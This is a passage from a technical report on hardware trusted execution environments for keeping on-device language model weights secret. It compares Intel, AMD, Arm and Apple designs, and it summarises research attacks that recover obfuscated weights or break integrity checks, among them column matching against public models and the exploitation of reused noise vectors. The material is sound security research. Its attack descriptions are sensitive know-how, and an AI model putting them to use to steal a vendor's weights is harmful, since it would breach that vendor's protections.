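Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates part of one program. The program puts its secrets in an enclave, and the processor stops everything else on the machine from reading or changing that memory. Intel (2026) describes this as the "smallest trust boundary" it offers, since the user has to trust only the processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave. But an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so developers usually have to adapt their programs.

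Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) protect a whole virtual machine (a complete operating system running as a guest) from the hypervisor, which divides the physical machine among its guests. Existing software runs in such a guest almost unchanged, but the user has to trust much more code. For CCA, *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) counts about half a million lines in the lowest layer of firmware, 33,000 in the firmware that manages protected guests, and at least 26 million in the guest's operating system. *AgenTEE* stresses that CCA removes the need to trust the hypervisor's 300,000 lines, but this is a small reduction by comparison. The guest's owner can at least choose its operating system.

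In CCA, a protected guest is called a realm. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that a table assigns each page of memory to one of four "worlds" (normal, secure, realm and root), and only the lowest layer of firmware can change the table. The hardware checks the table whenever the processor or another device accesses memory, and blocks the hypervisor from accessing realm pages. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time a realm gets, so it can stop the model from running.

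Arm's TrustZone, which *CCX* (2026) dates to 2004, has only two worlds, normal and secure. The secure world can read the normal world's memory, so a flaw in one secure program may endanger the whole phone. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) says that vendors therefore restrict what runs in the secure world. It gives a limit of 32 MB for OP-TEE, a widely used secure operating system, and notes that programs there have no access to the graphics unit.

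Apple's Secure Enclave is a small, separate processor on the same chip, with its own operating system. An app can use it to create a key or sign something but cannot run code in it, so despite the name, it is not an enclave like SGX's.

| Design | Isolates | Who has to be trusted | Memory encrypted | Protection against changes to memory | Who may install code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Intel; the enclave's developer | Yes | Cryptographic check on early chips; access control, with a cryptographic check only on some models, on large Xeons | Any developer, though early chips needed Intel's approval |
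| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Intel; all software in the guest | Yes | Access control; cryptographic check optional | Whoever runs the guest |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | AMD; all software in the guest | Yes | Access control | Whoever runs the guest |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Makers of the chip and firmware; all software in the guest | Yes | Access control; cryptographic check optional | Whoever runs the guest |
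| Arm TrustZone | Secure world | Makers of the chip and device; all secure-world software | Depends on the chip | Access control | Device maker and its partners |
| Apple Secure Enclave | Separate processor | Apple | Yes | Cryptographic check | Apple |

Access control blocks writes by other software, but it does not stop Rowhammer. A cryptographic check stores a short code with each block of memory and uses it to detect changes to the block. When the check failed on early SGX chips, the whole machine stopped until someone restarted it. This prevents wrong answers, but it also lets an attacker take the model out of service.

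The vendor's firmware is also a source of risk. In its sales material, Intel counts 55 reported vulnerabilities in AMD's confidential-computing firmware between 2023 and 2025, against 31 in its own. Intel is AMD's competitor, and the totals depend partly on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities, but neither number is small. *Sharing is caring* (2026) criticises SEV-SNP for relying on a closed-source security processor, although AMD published source code for some of its SEV firmware in 2023. Intel publishes the code of its TDX module.

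### How SGX left the PC

SGX began on ordinary PCs. Intel dates it to 2015, and HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) names the sixth-generation Core processors as the first to have it. In August 2019, Intel offered SGX on its entry-level Xeon E-2100 chips but was still preparing an add-in card to bring it to larger servers.

Intel then dropped SGX from PCs and kept it on servers. Intel's (2025) datasheet for 12th-generation Core processors lists SGX among technologies that "are no longer supported". Maruccia (2023), in *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*, says the ninth and tenth generations were the last PC chips with SGX, which would make the 11th the first without it, but HardenedVault puts the change at the 12th. On either account, most Intel PCs sold since 2022 lack SGX.

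Intel's stated reason for dropping SGX from its new PC chips was commercial. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Rao, an Intel vice president, wrote that the company had moved its PC plans towards "purpose-built security technologies" agreed with PC industry partners. He did not blame the security of SGX, although researchers had by then published many attacks on it. HardenedVault links to a report that the new chips would not play Blu-ray discs because they lacked SGX. The SGX enclave had protected a film studio's keys from the PC's owner, much as a vendor might use an enclave to keep model weights secret from a laptop's owner.

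Intel says it has no plans to deprecate SGX on the Xeon Scalable server processors that support it. Some older PCs also still have SGX, but they need their security updates. Maruccia describes a flaw disclosed in February 2023 that could leak information when ninth- and tenth-generation Core chips used enclaves.

### How much fits in an enclave

SGX sets aside a region of memory for enclaves. Researchers usually give its size on the early PC chips as 128 MB, of which programs can use about 93 MB. The eight-bit Llama-3-8B from the earlier example needs 8.1 GB, about 87 times what programs can use. SGX can move encrypted pages in and out of the region, but it would have to move several gigabytes for every token.

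Current Xeons have far more room. Intel's list of processors with SGX, in a 2024 version, gives these maximum sizes:

| Processor family | Enclave memory per processor |
|---|---|
| Xeon 6, for servers | 512 GB |
| Xeon D-1700 to D-2800, for small servers and edge equipment | 64 GB |
| Xeon E-2300, for entry-level servers | 0.5 GB |

The introduction to the list gives 512 MB per processor for the larger Xeons, but also 1 TB for systems with several processors. The "MB" should be "GB", since two processors with 512 GB each make 1 TB. Anyone who copied the wrong figure into a threat model would wrongly conclude that no useful language model fits in memory.

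The Xeon D supports enclaves, which edge devices generally lack. Intel recommends it for SGX-protected equipment outside the data centre, and 64 GB is ample for Llama-3-8B. The model would answer slowly, because SGX does not extend to a graphics card and the model would have to run on the processor's own cores. Enclaves can also slow a large server. On Intel's Xeon Max processors, they can use only DDR memory, not the faster HBM memory in the package.

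### Graphics cards and neural processors

A TEE in the main processor does not automatically cover a graphics card's memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing, introduced with the H100 data-centre card, adds a TEE to the card itself. The card blocks the host's access to protected graphics memory, encrypts data passing between itself and the protected virtual machine, and provides its own attestation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes how the H100 works with AMD SEV-SNP, which protects the part of the program on the main processor. NVIDIA does not offer confidential computing on its GeForce consumer cards.

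Intel's TDX Connect lets a protected virtual machine and a graphics card exchange data directly over an encrypted link. Intel promotes it for "edge environments" as well as clouds, but it requires a particular kind of Xeon 6 processor, updated firmware, a suitable operating system and a card that supports the necessary protocol. Few offices have such a machine. Microsoft describes its work on adding TDX Connect to its cloud service as "in early development".

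According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, CCA by itself protects only work on the main processor. Mordaunt describes an extension called device assignment, which lets a realm check a graphics card's signed evidence and then give the card access to the realm's memory. The card and the operating system must also support device assignment, and developers are still adding that support to Linux.

On phones, the graphics unit and neural processor share main memory with the CPU, so the TEE has to control which parts of that memory they can access. A phone's TEE can also use neural hardware itself. On recent Apple chips, the Secure Enclave matches faces using a protected mode of the neural processor, but developers cannot use that mode for a language model.

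### Phones and their virtual machines

Phone makers use TrustZone for a few jobs of their own, such as authentication and Widevine, which protects films from copying (*AgenTEE*). An ordinary Android app can ask the phone to keep a cryptographic key in the TEE and use the key for it, but the app's developer cannot install code there. "Supports hardware-backed keys" in a phone's specification therefore doesn't mean that a developer can put a model in the TEE.

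Some Android phones also have protected virtual machines, part of the Android Virtualization Framework. A small hypervisor uses the processor's address-translation hardware to keep the main Android system out of these machines' memory, so malware that has taken over Android cannot simply read it. *AgenTEE*'s claim that they have no hardware-enforced protection is therefore a little too strong. But a flaw in the hypervisor would expose them, and the framework adds no memory encryption to stop someone who probes the chips.

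A protected virtual machine can use a share of ordinary memory, which makes it more promising for a language model than TrustZone's small reserved area. However, Android has reserved the interface for creating these virtual machines mainly for system software and preinstalled apps. They also do not normally have access to the graphics unit or neural processor, so a model runs more slowly in them. A phone maker could remove both obstacles for its own assistant, but a developer who publishes through an app store cannot.

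Windows PCs have a similar feature, virtualization-based security, which uses the hypervisor to isolate login credentials and some applications. Many PCs and laptops also have a TPM, a component that stores keys and records which software the machine loaded at startup. A TPM can withhold a model's decryption key from an altered system, but once the system has the key and decrypts the weights, they are in ordinary memory.

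### Whether anyone can buy Arm CCA

CCA would suit edge devices better than TrustZone. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, it can assign memory to a realm page by page while the device is running, whereas TrustZone's memory regions are coarse and hard to change. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* reported that Arm expected chips to arrive two to three years after its 2021 announcement, and that CCA was an optional part of Armv9.2. A phone advertised as having an "Armv9" processor may therefore lack CCA, so the feature to look for is the Realm Management Extension.

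In April 2026, *AgenTEE* reported that CCA hardware was still not commercially available. Its experiments used a Radxa Rock 5B, a small development board, with software that imitates CCA. Results from such a board help estimate speed, but it lacks the hardware checks that CCA's security depends on.

Servers are slightly further ahead. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA and encrypts memory by default. Tom's Hardware reported that the chip was running in Microsoft's own data centres before customers could use it. *Building the cloud foundation for agentic AI with Microsoft Azure Cobalt 200* (Nori, 2026) describes a preview of virtual machines announced at Microsoft's Build 2026 conference. But an ordinary virtual machine on a chip with CCA is not a realm, and the announcement, as Nori describes it, does not promise customers realms. In July 2026, Mordaunt wrote that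 Arm was still adding support to the main version of Linux for hosting realms.

There is no evidence that any phone or laptop on sale in 2026 offers CCA to its owner or to app developers. A threat model for a current consumer device should treat CCA as absent unless the manufacturer documents support for it.

### What attestation proves

Abdollahi and colleagues set out how a vendor can use attestation to send secret weights to a CCA realm:

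1. The device loads a publicly available system image into a realm and starts it. From then on, the hypervisor cannot add anything to the realm's memory.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the vendor.
3. The realm asks the firmware for an attestation report, which identifies the realm's initial contents and the firmware version, and forwards it to the vendor.
4. The vendor checks the report against the values it expects and, if they match, sends the model.

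The model arrives after the realm has started, so the attestation report on the realm's initial contents does not cover the weights. The realm has to check the weights separately, for instance against a signature from the vendor. Attestation also doesn't show that the realm's software is free of bugs, and a correct report at startup doesn't rule out a later exploit.

Attestation also depends on maintenance. When Intel fixes a flaw in SGX or TDX, it changes which firmware version counts as trustworthy. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* says that all relevant parties have to deploy the updates. A vendor that requires the latest version may lock out customers who have not updated, but if it accepts older versions, it may send its weights to a machine with a known flaw. Intel plans to end the older of its two attestation methods for Xeon E chips when it stops servicing those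 chips. Someone who expects an embedded machine to run for ten years needs to know which method it uses.

Attestation on phones is usually narrower. Android can certify that a key is in secure hardware and report whether the phone started an approved system. Apple's App Attest gives a developer's server evidence that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Neither shows that a language model is running inside a TEE. Anyone who claims that a device "supports attestation" should therefore specify what the evidence identifies and who checks it.

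### What common devices offer

On a PC or server, the best starting point is the processor's exact model number. Intel's list of SGX processors omits some older ones, so an unlisted processor may still support SGX. Even if a processor supports SGX, it may be switched off in the machine's firmware settings. On Linux, the `sgx` flag in `/proc/cpuinfo` shows that the processor supports SGX and that the firmware has enabled it.

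| Platform | TEE | Open to third-party developers | Usable memory | GPU or neural processor | Attestation | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with Xeon 6 | SGX, TDX | Yes | Up to 512 GB per processor for SGX; most of the main memory for TDX | With TDX and a suitable card | Yes | 2024 and 2026 |
| AMD server with NVIDIA H100 | SEV-SNP and the card's own TEE | Yes | Most of the main and graphics memory | Yes | Yes, for both parts | May 2026 |
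| Microsoft server with Cobalt 200 | CCA | Realms not confirmed | Undocumented | Undocumented | Part of CCA; customer access not confirmed | 2026 |
| Edge server with Xeon D | SGX | Yes | Up to 64 GB | No | Yes | 2024 |
| PC with ninth- or tenth-generation Core | SGX on supported models | Yes | Small; varies by model | No | Yes, with current updates | 2023 |
| PC with 12th-generation Core | No SGX | Windows offers hypervisor-based isolation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Startup state, through a TPM | May 2025 |
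| Android phone, secure world | TrustZone | As a service for keys; not for code | 32 MB in OP-TEE; varies | Not normally | Keys and startup state | 2025 and 2026 |
| Android phone, protected virtual machine | Hypervisor-based; some phones | Mainly preinstalled software | A share of ordinary memory | Not normally | Varies | April 2026; confirm for the phone |
| iPhone, iPad or Mac with Apple silicon | Secure Enclave | As a service for keys; not for code | None for apps | For Apple's face recognition on some devices | Keys or apps; varies by device | Long-standing design; confirm for the model |
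| Jetson Orin module | TrustZone with OP-TEE | Yes, for whoever controls the board's firmware | Small reserved area | Not by default | Depends on the board maker | Long-standing design; confirm for the software version |

The Jetson row shows that some TrustZone devices are open to developers. A company that builds a robot around a Jetson module controls its firmware and can install its own secure programs. It still has to find enough protected memory and give the secure world safe access to the graphics unit, which is a substantial engineering project.

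### Is it true that edge devices have no secure enclave?

Most phones have a TEE, so the claim that a device has no secure enclave, in its usual meaning, is false for them. That TEE may protect payment keys and fingerprints well while the language model runs in ordinary memory. The claim is true of a recent Intel PC if "enclave" means SGX, which these PCs lack. *AgenTEE* lists TDX among the TEEs used on edge devices, but Rao describes TDX as a feature of Xeon processors, so it applies to a company's own server rather than to a laptop.

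The claim is also false for some edge servers. A Xeon D machine can hold a whole model in its enclaves, and a company with a suitable server on its premises can have the same TEE as a cloud provider. The claim may therefore be true of only some machines in a deployment.

Few consumer devices give developers a TEE that can hold a large language model and run it at a useful speed. A threat model can specify what the TEE protects on a given device, so that readers can check it. For a third-party app on an Android phone, it might read: "The phone's TEE protects the key to the model file, but the decrypted weights and the user's prompts are in ordinary memory."

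## Running a language model inside a trusted execution environment

Researchers have tried two ways of keeping decrypted weights out of ordinary memory. Some put the whole model in the TEE, and a 2026 prototype did this at a tolerable speed on an Arm development board. Others keep part of the model in the TEE and send the rest, usually obfuscated, to a graphics card that the attacker can observe. These partitioned designs are meant to be faster, but researchers have broken many of them.

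### How much memory and time a model needs

The TEE has to hold the weights, the key-value cache, the activations and the program itself. For Llama-3-8B at four bits per weight and a conversation of 8,000 tokens, the data alone comes to about

4 GB + 1 GB + 0.3 GB = 5.3 GB.

OP-TEE's 32 MB would hold less than 1 per cent of the model. Each of the model's 32 layers has a matrix of 14,336 by 4,096 weights, which takes 29 MB at four bits and would nearly fill that memory by itself. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the secure memory of TrustZone devices at 16 to 64 MB.

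A manufacturer could set aside more memory, but TrustZone can protect only contiguous blocks. Finding several contiguous gigabytes is slow on a running system, so manufacturers usually reserve secure memory when the device starts. Reserving 5.3 GB on a 12 GB phone would tie up nearly half its memory, even when nobody was using the model.

The neural processor is another obstacle because it normally runs under the ordinary operating system and has no access to secure memory. Without it, the model has to run on the CPU. On the board that Wang and colleagues used for their prototype, TZ-LLM, the CPU took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with the eight-bit Llama-3-8B. Starting the model from scratch took another 11.6 seconds, so the user would have waited almost three minutes for the first word. The startup time included up to 4.2 seconds to free the memory, 0.9 to decrypt the weights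 and about four to read them from storage.

### The whole model in TrustZone

TZ-LLM aims to keep a vendor's weights secret from an attacker who controls the ordinary operating system and all its apps. The attacker may also control other programs inside the TEE, and can try to make other hardware on the chip read the secure memory. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the memory, side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing) and attempts to stop the model from running. They trust the secure operating system, a small driver for the neural processor, and the program they adapted from the open-source llama.cpp to run the model.

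TZ-LLM takes memory from the ordinary system when a request arrives and returns it afterwards. It loads the weights piece by piece:

1. Linux frees a block of memory next to the part the model already occupies, and moves other programs' data out of the way if necessary.
2. The secure operating system checks that the block really is adjacent.
3. The ordinary file system reads encrypted weights into the block. TrustZone doesn't protect the block yet, but an attacker who looks there finds only ciphertext.
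4. The secure operating system extends the protected region over the block, which shuts out the ordinary system.
5. The program in the TEE decrypts the weights, using a key that only the secure operating system can unlock. It also verifies a checksum, in case the ordinary system supplied a forged file.

To give memory back, the secure operating system wipes it and shrinks the region from the end. The key-value cache and activations have a separate region, so they can grow without breaking up the block of weights.

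The model always uses its layers in the same order, so the program can load weights before it needs them. While the neural processor works on one layer, the storage drive reads a later one and the processor's cores free memory or decrypt weights. The cores also do some of the model's arithmetic, so TZ-LLM divides the freeing and decrypting into small steps that it can interrupt when arithmetic is ready. If memory isn't short after a reply, TZ-LLM keeps the first layers' weights in memory so that the next request can start at once while the rest load.

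This works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because TZ-LLM loads even the weights that a request doesn't use.

Sharing the neural processor took a different solution. Its full driver has about 60,000 lines of code and depends on much of Linux, so moving it into the TEE would have added a lot of code that might contain flaws. Two complete drivers would also have needed 32 milliseconds for each handover. Wang and colleagues left scheduling and power management with the ordinary driver and put about 1,000 lines in the TEE. For each secure job, the TEE places an empty job in the ordinary queue. When its turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the neural processor, and the TEE's driver does three things:

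1. It blocks ordinary software from the neural processor's controls.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the neural processor access to secure memory.

The order matters because malware could otherwise start a job just before the handover and use it to copy the weights. The TEE also numbers its jobs so that it can detect when a hostile driver repeats or reorders them.

Malware that controls the phone can still copy prompts and answers outside the TEE. TZ-LLM also provides only limited protection for the weights' integrity. Its checksum detects a forged file during loading, but not a bit that flips afterwards, and the first layers may stay in memory from one request to the next.

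### How fast TZ-LLM is

The test machine was an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of LPDDR4X memory. It ran OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system. Wang and colleagues tested four models at eight-bit precision: TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B. They used prompts from chat, summarisation and phone-automation benchmarks, and compared TZ-LLM with three other ways of running the models.

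| Compared with | Time to first token | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the TEE, loaded from scratch, without the neural processor | 76 to 91 per cent shorter | 1 to 23 per cent faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage for each request | 5 to 28 per cent longer | 1 to 5 per cent slower |
| Unprotected model, already in memory | 8 to 21 per cent longer on two benchmarks; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third | 1 to 5 per cent slower |

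The large gains in the first row come mostly from the neural processor, which a naive design would leave unused. The last row is the better guide for a vendor whose model normally stays in memory. The high overhead in that row is for UltraChat, whose short prompts leave little computation to overlap with loading the weights. Keeping more weights in secure memory reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

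The neural processor processes a 512-token prompt for the eight-bit Llama-3-8B 12.5 times as fast as the cores, cutting the time from 164 seconds to about 13. At that prompt length, TZ-LLM took 13 to 19 per cent longer than an unprotected model in memory, so the user would wait about 15 seconds. Most of that delay comes from the board's modest hardware rather than the TEE.

TZ-LLM also slows the rest of the system a little. Benchmark scores for ordinary programs fell by up to 6.7 per cent while it was taking memory, and programs that shared the neural processor lost up to 3.8 per cent of their performance on top of the normal slowdown from sharing.

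Wang and colleagues considered using a hypervisor, which can protect scattered pages and so needs no contiguous block. In their tests, the hypervisor slowed ordinary programs by 2.0 per cent on average and 9.8 per cent at worst while the protection was on. ASGARD, a design for on-device neural networks, does use virtualization to bring the accelerator on existing Arm chips inside the protected area. The overhead is "near-zero", according to the abstract reprinted by Security Boulevard (2026).

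### The whole model in an Arm CCA realm

Arm CCA allocates memory page by page, so a model doesn't need a contiguous block. Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in realms, from a 9 MB image classifier to the 1.2 GB TinyLlama. They had no CCA hardware, so they used Arm's simulator, which counts the instructions a processor would execute but doesn't reproduce the timing of its caches and memory.

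Running a model in a realm took 17 to 22 per cent more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. For TinyLlama, the count rose from 82 billion to 97 billion per request. The increase comes largely from interrupts, such as timer signals, which have to pass through CCA's firmware before the hypervisor can handle them. Abdollahi and colleagues call the figures a first approximation. They ran the models only on simulated processor cores, so the study does not show how fast a realm would be on a phone or with a neural processor.

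They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attacker outside the realm can only send inputs and read the outputs, which gives them less information than reading the weights would. The paper reports that the realm lowered the attacker's success rate by 12.4 percentage points for the image classifier AlexNet and 4.2 for another, ResNet18, an average of 8.3. The ResNet18 figure appears to leave out the last of that model's nine results. Including it gives a reduction of 4.8 points for ResNet18 and 8.6 overall.

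The benefit was uneven. On one image dataset with 100 categories, the realm lowered the attacker's success rate against AlexNet by up to 34 percentage points. But in three of the 18 comparisons, the attacker with full access did worse than the one outside the realm. With ResNet18 inside a realm, the attacker was still correct about 77 per cent of the time on average.

Abdollahi and colleagues didn't run this test on their three language models. They note that access to the weights has not consistently improved membership attacks on language models. A realm may therefore do little to protect the privacy of a language model's training data, even if it hides the weights completely. It also doesn't keep prompts private from the ordinary system, because they reach the realm through a shared folder.

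### Sending part of the model outside the TEE

Partitioned designs come from research on TEEs that could use only the CPU cores. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running a whole model in such a TEE. A graphics card is much faster, but the attacker can read its memory.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying inputs *X* by weight matrices *W*. Many designs do the lighter steps in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and give the graphics card *W*′, a disguised version of *W*. The card returns *XW*′, and the TEE recovers *XW* from it.

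The TEE must be able to undo the disguise with little computation. Adding a matrix *R* of random numbers would hide *W* well, but the TEE would have to subtract *XR*, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* points out that calculating *XR* takes as much work as calculating *XW*. Designers therefore use simpler disguises, such as reordering the matrix's columns or multiplying them by secret numbers.

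SOTER (2022) keeps a random selection of layers in the TEE, 20 per cent in the version that Zhang and colleagues tested. It multiplies the weights of each remaining layer by a secret number and sends them to the graphics card. ShadowNet (2023) was designed for image models. It runs the non-linear steps in the TEE, and it transforms and reorders all the convolution layers, which hold most of the weights, before sending them out. Other designs keep only the first or last layers in the TEE and leave the rest in plain form.

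TransLinkGuard adapts the idea to language models by reordering their weights. Saini and colleagues show that the reordering cancels out in the attention step, so the graphics card calculates the correct queries, keys and values in plain form. This may be acceptable when the attacker is the device's owner, since the prompts are their own, but malware could use these values to help recover the user's prompt, as discussed earlier for split models.

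### Rebuilding the hidden part

Companies often start from a public model and train it further on private data. An attacker can then use the public model as a good first guess at the weights he cannot see. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack against five designs, including SOTER and ShadowNet. The attacker built a copy from the exposed weights and the public model, then trained it on the protected model's answers to his queries. The number of queries he could make was less than 1 per cent of the size of the original training set.

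When the model was partitioned, the attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those he could make when the whole model was in the TEE. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so partitioning reduced the accuracy of his copies by roughly a tenth. Membership inference was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate against the partitioned designs as against the fully shielded model, and 1.36 times as accurate against an unprotected model.

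Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers training the model before dividing it. Training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so dividing it afterwards cannot separate private weights from public ones. Putting more of the model in the TEE helps, but the amount needed varied so much between models and datasets that they found no setting to recommend.

TEESlice divides the model before the private training. A public model runs on the graphics card, and the private training affects only small added parts that stay in the TEE. In its designers' tests, this gave the model the same protection as putting all of it in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partitioned designs. TEESlice suits a company that needs to hide only what it added to an open model, rather than a vendor that wants to hide the whole model. It also requires the developer to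 change the model and its training.

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to larger models that companies adapt with LoRA add-ons. Keeping every add-on in the TEE requires moving too much data between the TEE and the graphics card. AegisGuard therefore keeps only the add-ons estimated to be most useful to a thief, so its security depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

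The experiments in *No Privacy Left Outside* assumed that the user sees only a label, such as "cat". Zhang and colleagues found this to be true of all 24 Android apps they checked. A language model returns whole sentences, so an attacker may learn more from each query than in these experiments.

### Better disguises and how they failed

Many newer designs change how they disguise the weights, but still use a disguise simple enough for the TEE to undo quickly. Reordering and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix doesn't change their directions, so an attacker can match them to the columns of a public model. For example, suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4) and private training changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The TEE doubles it and moves it elsewhere in the matrix, so the attacker sees (6.2, 7.8). This column still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), with a cosine similarity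 of 0.9996 (identical directions score 1). Real columns have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a wrong column is very unlikely to match as closely.

Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*, used this weakness in 2025 for an attack called ArrowMatch. They then proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each column *w*<sub>*i*</sub> away from its original direction by adding a secret multiple of a vector *v*:

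*w*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*i*</sub> + *q*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*.

The numbers *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> differ from column to column, but *v* is the same for the whole matrix. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found *v* by looking for a direction that all the columns share, then removed it and matched the columns to the public model. In six tests on text and image models, they recovered 99.92 to 100 per cent of the hidden order without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs.

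ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies some modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues object that the designers rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like Learning with Errors, but did not show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem.

Adding more secret directions weakened the attack without stopping it. Raising the number from 64 to 512 cut the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 95.5 to 48.1 per cent, but the attack still recovered 99.98 per cent of the column order. Using more directions also increases the TEE's workload.

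LoRO, another 2025 design, adds a matrix built from a few directions. Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, reports that it takes 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, compared with 112 times for a model entirely in the TEE. In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* showed that LoRO, ArrowCloak, SOTER, TransLinkGuard and three other designs all disguise their weights in ways that fit one formula:

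*W*′ = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

Here *S* changes a few scattered weights, *L* adds a pattern made from a few directions, *D* rescales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these completely hides the columns' directions. *D* and Π don't change the directions, *S* changes too few weights to hide them, and *L* hides only the part of each column that lies along its own few directions.

The attack, called Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same weights. Some designs supply these versions by repeatedly changing the disguise as a precaution. The paper also proposes a stronger disguise, which resisted Collapse on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Nobody has tested it against an attack adapted to it, and the paper does not claim it would withstand one.

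These attacks need a public model for comparison, so a vendor that trained a secret model from scratch would be much less exposed to them. Saini and colleagues found another weakness that attackers can exploit without a public model. To hide how it reorders the activations, TransLinkGuard's TEE first adds random noise *m* to them, then later subtracts the noise's effect, *mW*. Calculating a new *mW* each time takes over 70 milliseconds per layer for Llama-3-8B, or more than two seconds per token. A shortcut is to store about ten noise vectors with their effects and mix them in new proportions each time, which takes 0.23 milliseconds.

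All the noise is then a mixture of the same ten vectors. If the attacker sends in zeros, the TEE returns only noise, and from slightly more than ten samples he can work out which directions to filter out. He can then send in one number at a time and see where it ends up. Recovering one layer's secrets took 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on school mathematics problems.

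Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard that used stored noise. A system that made fresh noise each time would resist the attack, but on their server fresh noise raised the wait for the first token from 3.61 to 187 seconds. Even with stored noise, the system generated only 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 for the unprotected model, because the graphics card kept waiting for the TEE. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off between security and speed in *SLIM*, and propose their system as a way to avoid it.

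### What each design protects

Some partitioned designs also try to protect integrity. SOTER's TEE mixes test inputs with the real ones and checks whether the graphics card returns the right results for the test inputs. It makes the test inputs from ten stored vectors, so Saini and colleagues could recognise them. An attacker who recognises the test inputs can return correct results for them and falsify the rest. Saini and colleagues say the same attack works on TSQP, a design for quantized models, if TSQP also uses stored vectors.

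*Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes a way to check a model's integrity without hiding its weights. The method builds a watermark into the model's activations, and a TEE checks for the watermark to detect a replaced or forged model.

The table lists what each design is meant to protect and what researchers have since found.

| Design | Protects | Attacker | Result so far |
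|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Secrecy of the weights; detects a forged model file | Controls the ordinary system and other TEE programs | Prototype on one board |
| Model in a CCA realm | Secrecy of the weights and training data | Controls the ordinary system | Simulation only |
| SOTER | Secrecy of the weights; integrity of the card's results | Controls everything outside the TEE | Both broken |
| ShadowNet | Secrecy of the weights | Controls everything outside the TEE | Broken with a public model |
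| TransLinkGuard | Secrecy of the weights | Controls everything outside the TEE | Broken with a public model, or without one if it reuses stored noise |
| ArrowCloak, LoRO | Secrecy of the weights | Controls everything outside the TEE | Broken with a public model |
| TEESlice | Secrecy of the privately trained parts and their training data | Has the public model and can send a limited number of queries | As good as full shielding in its designers' tests |
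| Watermark attestation | Integrity: which model is running | Replaces or imitates the model | Tested by its designers on Llama, Qwen and Phi models |

None of these designs guarantees that prompts stay secret from malware that controls the ordinary system, so they suit a vendor that wants to keep its weights secret rather than a user such as the clinic.

A partitioned design also has the access problem described earlier, because part of the program still has to run in the TEE. A phone maker could install one, but it could also install something like TZ-LLM, which keeps all the weights inside the TEE and slowed generation by less than 5 per cent. Partitioning makes more sense on an edge server with SGX and an ordinary graphics card, because SGX cannot protect the card. Even there, TEESlice is a better choice than a disguise if the base model is public.

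### What remains when the whole model is inside

A user can still copy a model's behaviour by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Putting the whole model in the TEE doesn't prevent this, so Zhang and colleagues treat limiting attackers to this method as the best result any partitioned design can achieve. The TEE can make copying slower, though. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that the software in a realm could enforce an expiry date or a maximum number of requests, which would be harder for the device's owner to remove than a limit in an ordinary app.

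Side channels also remain. TZ-LLM exposes to the ordinary system how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each job on the neural processor takes. This may reveal the model's structure, though that structure is already known if the vendor started from a public model. Wang and colleagues knew of no side-channel attack that had stolen the weights of a language model on a device. HyperTheft, cited by Abdollahi and colleagues, recovered the weights of smaller neural networks from a TEE by observing changes in encrypted memory. On a TrustZone chip without memory encryption, an attacker who can tap the memory chips can recover the weights more easily.

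A bug inside the TEE can undo its protection completely. TZ-LLM runs a large program there that has to process whatever prompt the attacker sends. If a malformed prompt triggers a bug, the attacker may get the decrypted weights. Wang and colleagues limit the damage by running the model and the neural processor's driver without special privileges, so an attacker who takes over either one cannot access the memory of other secure programs. They also added only about 100 lines to the secure operating system's 17,000. A flaw in that operating system would still expose the weights, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found serious vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems. A vendor whose model runs in TrustZone therefore depends on the phone maker to keep fixing these flaws for as long as customers use the phone.

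## Allowing for an attacker who has the device in hand

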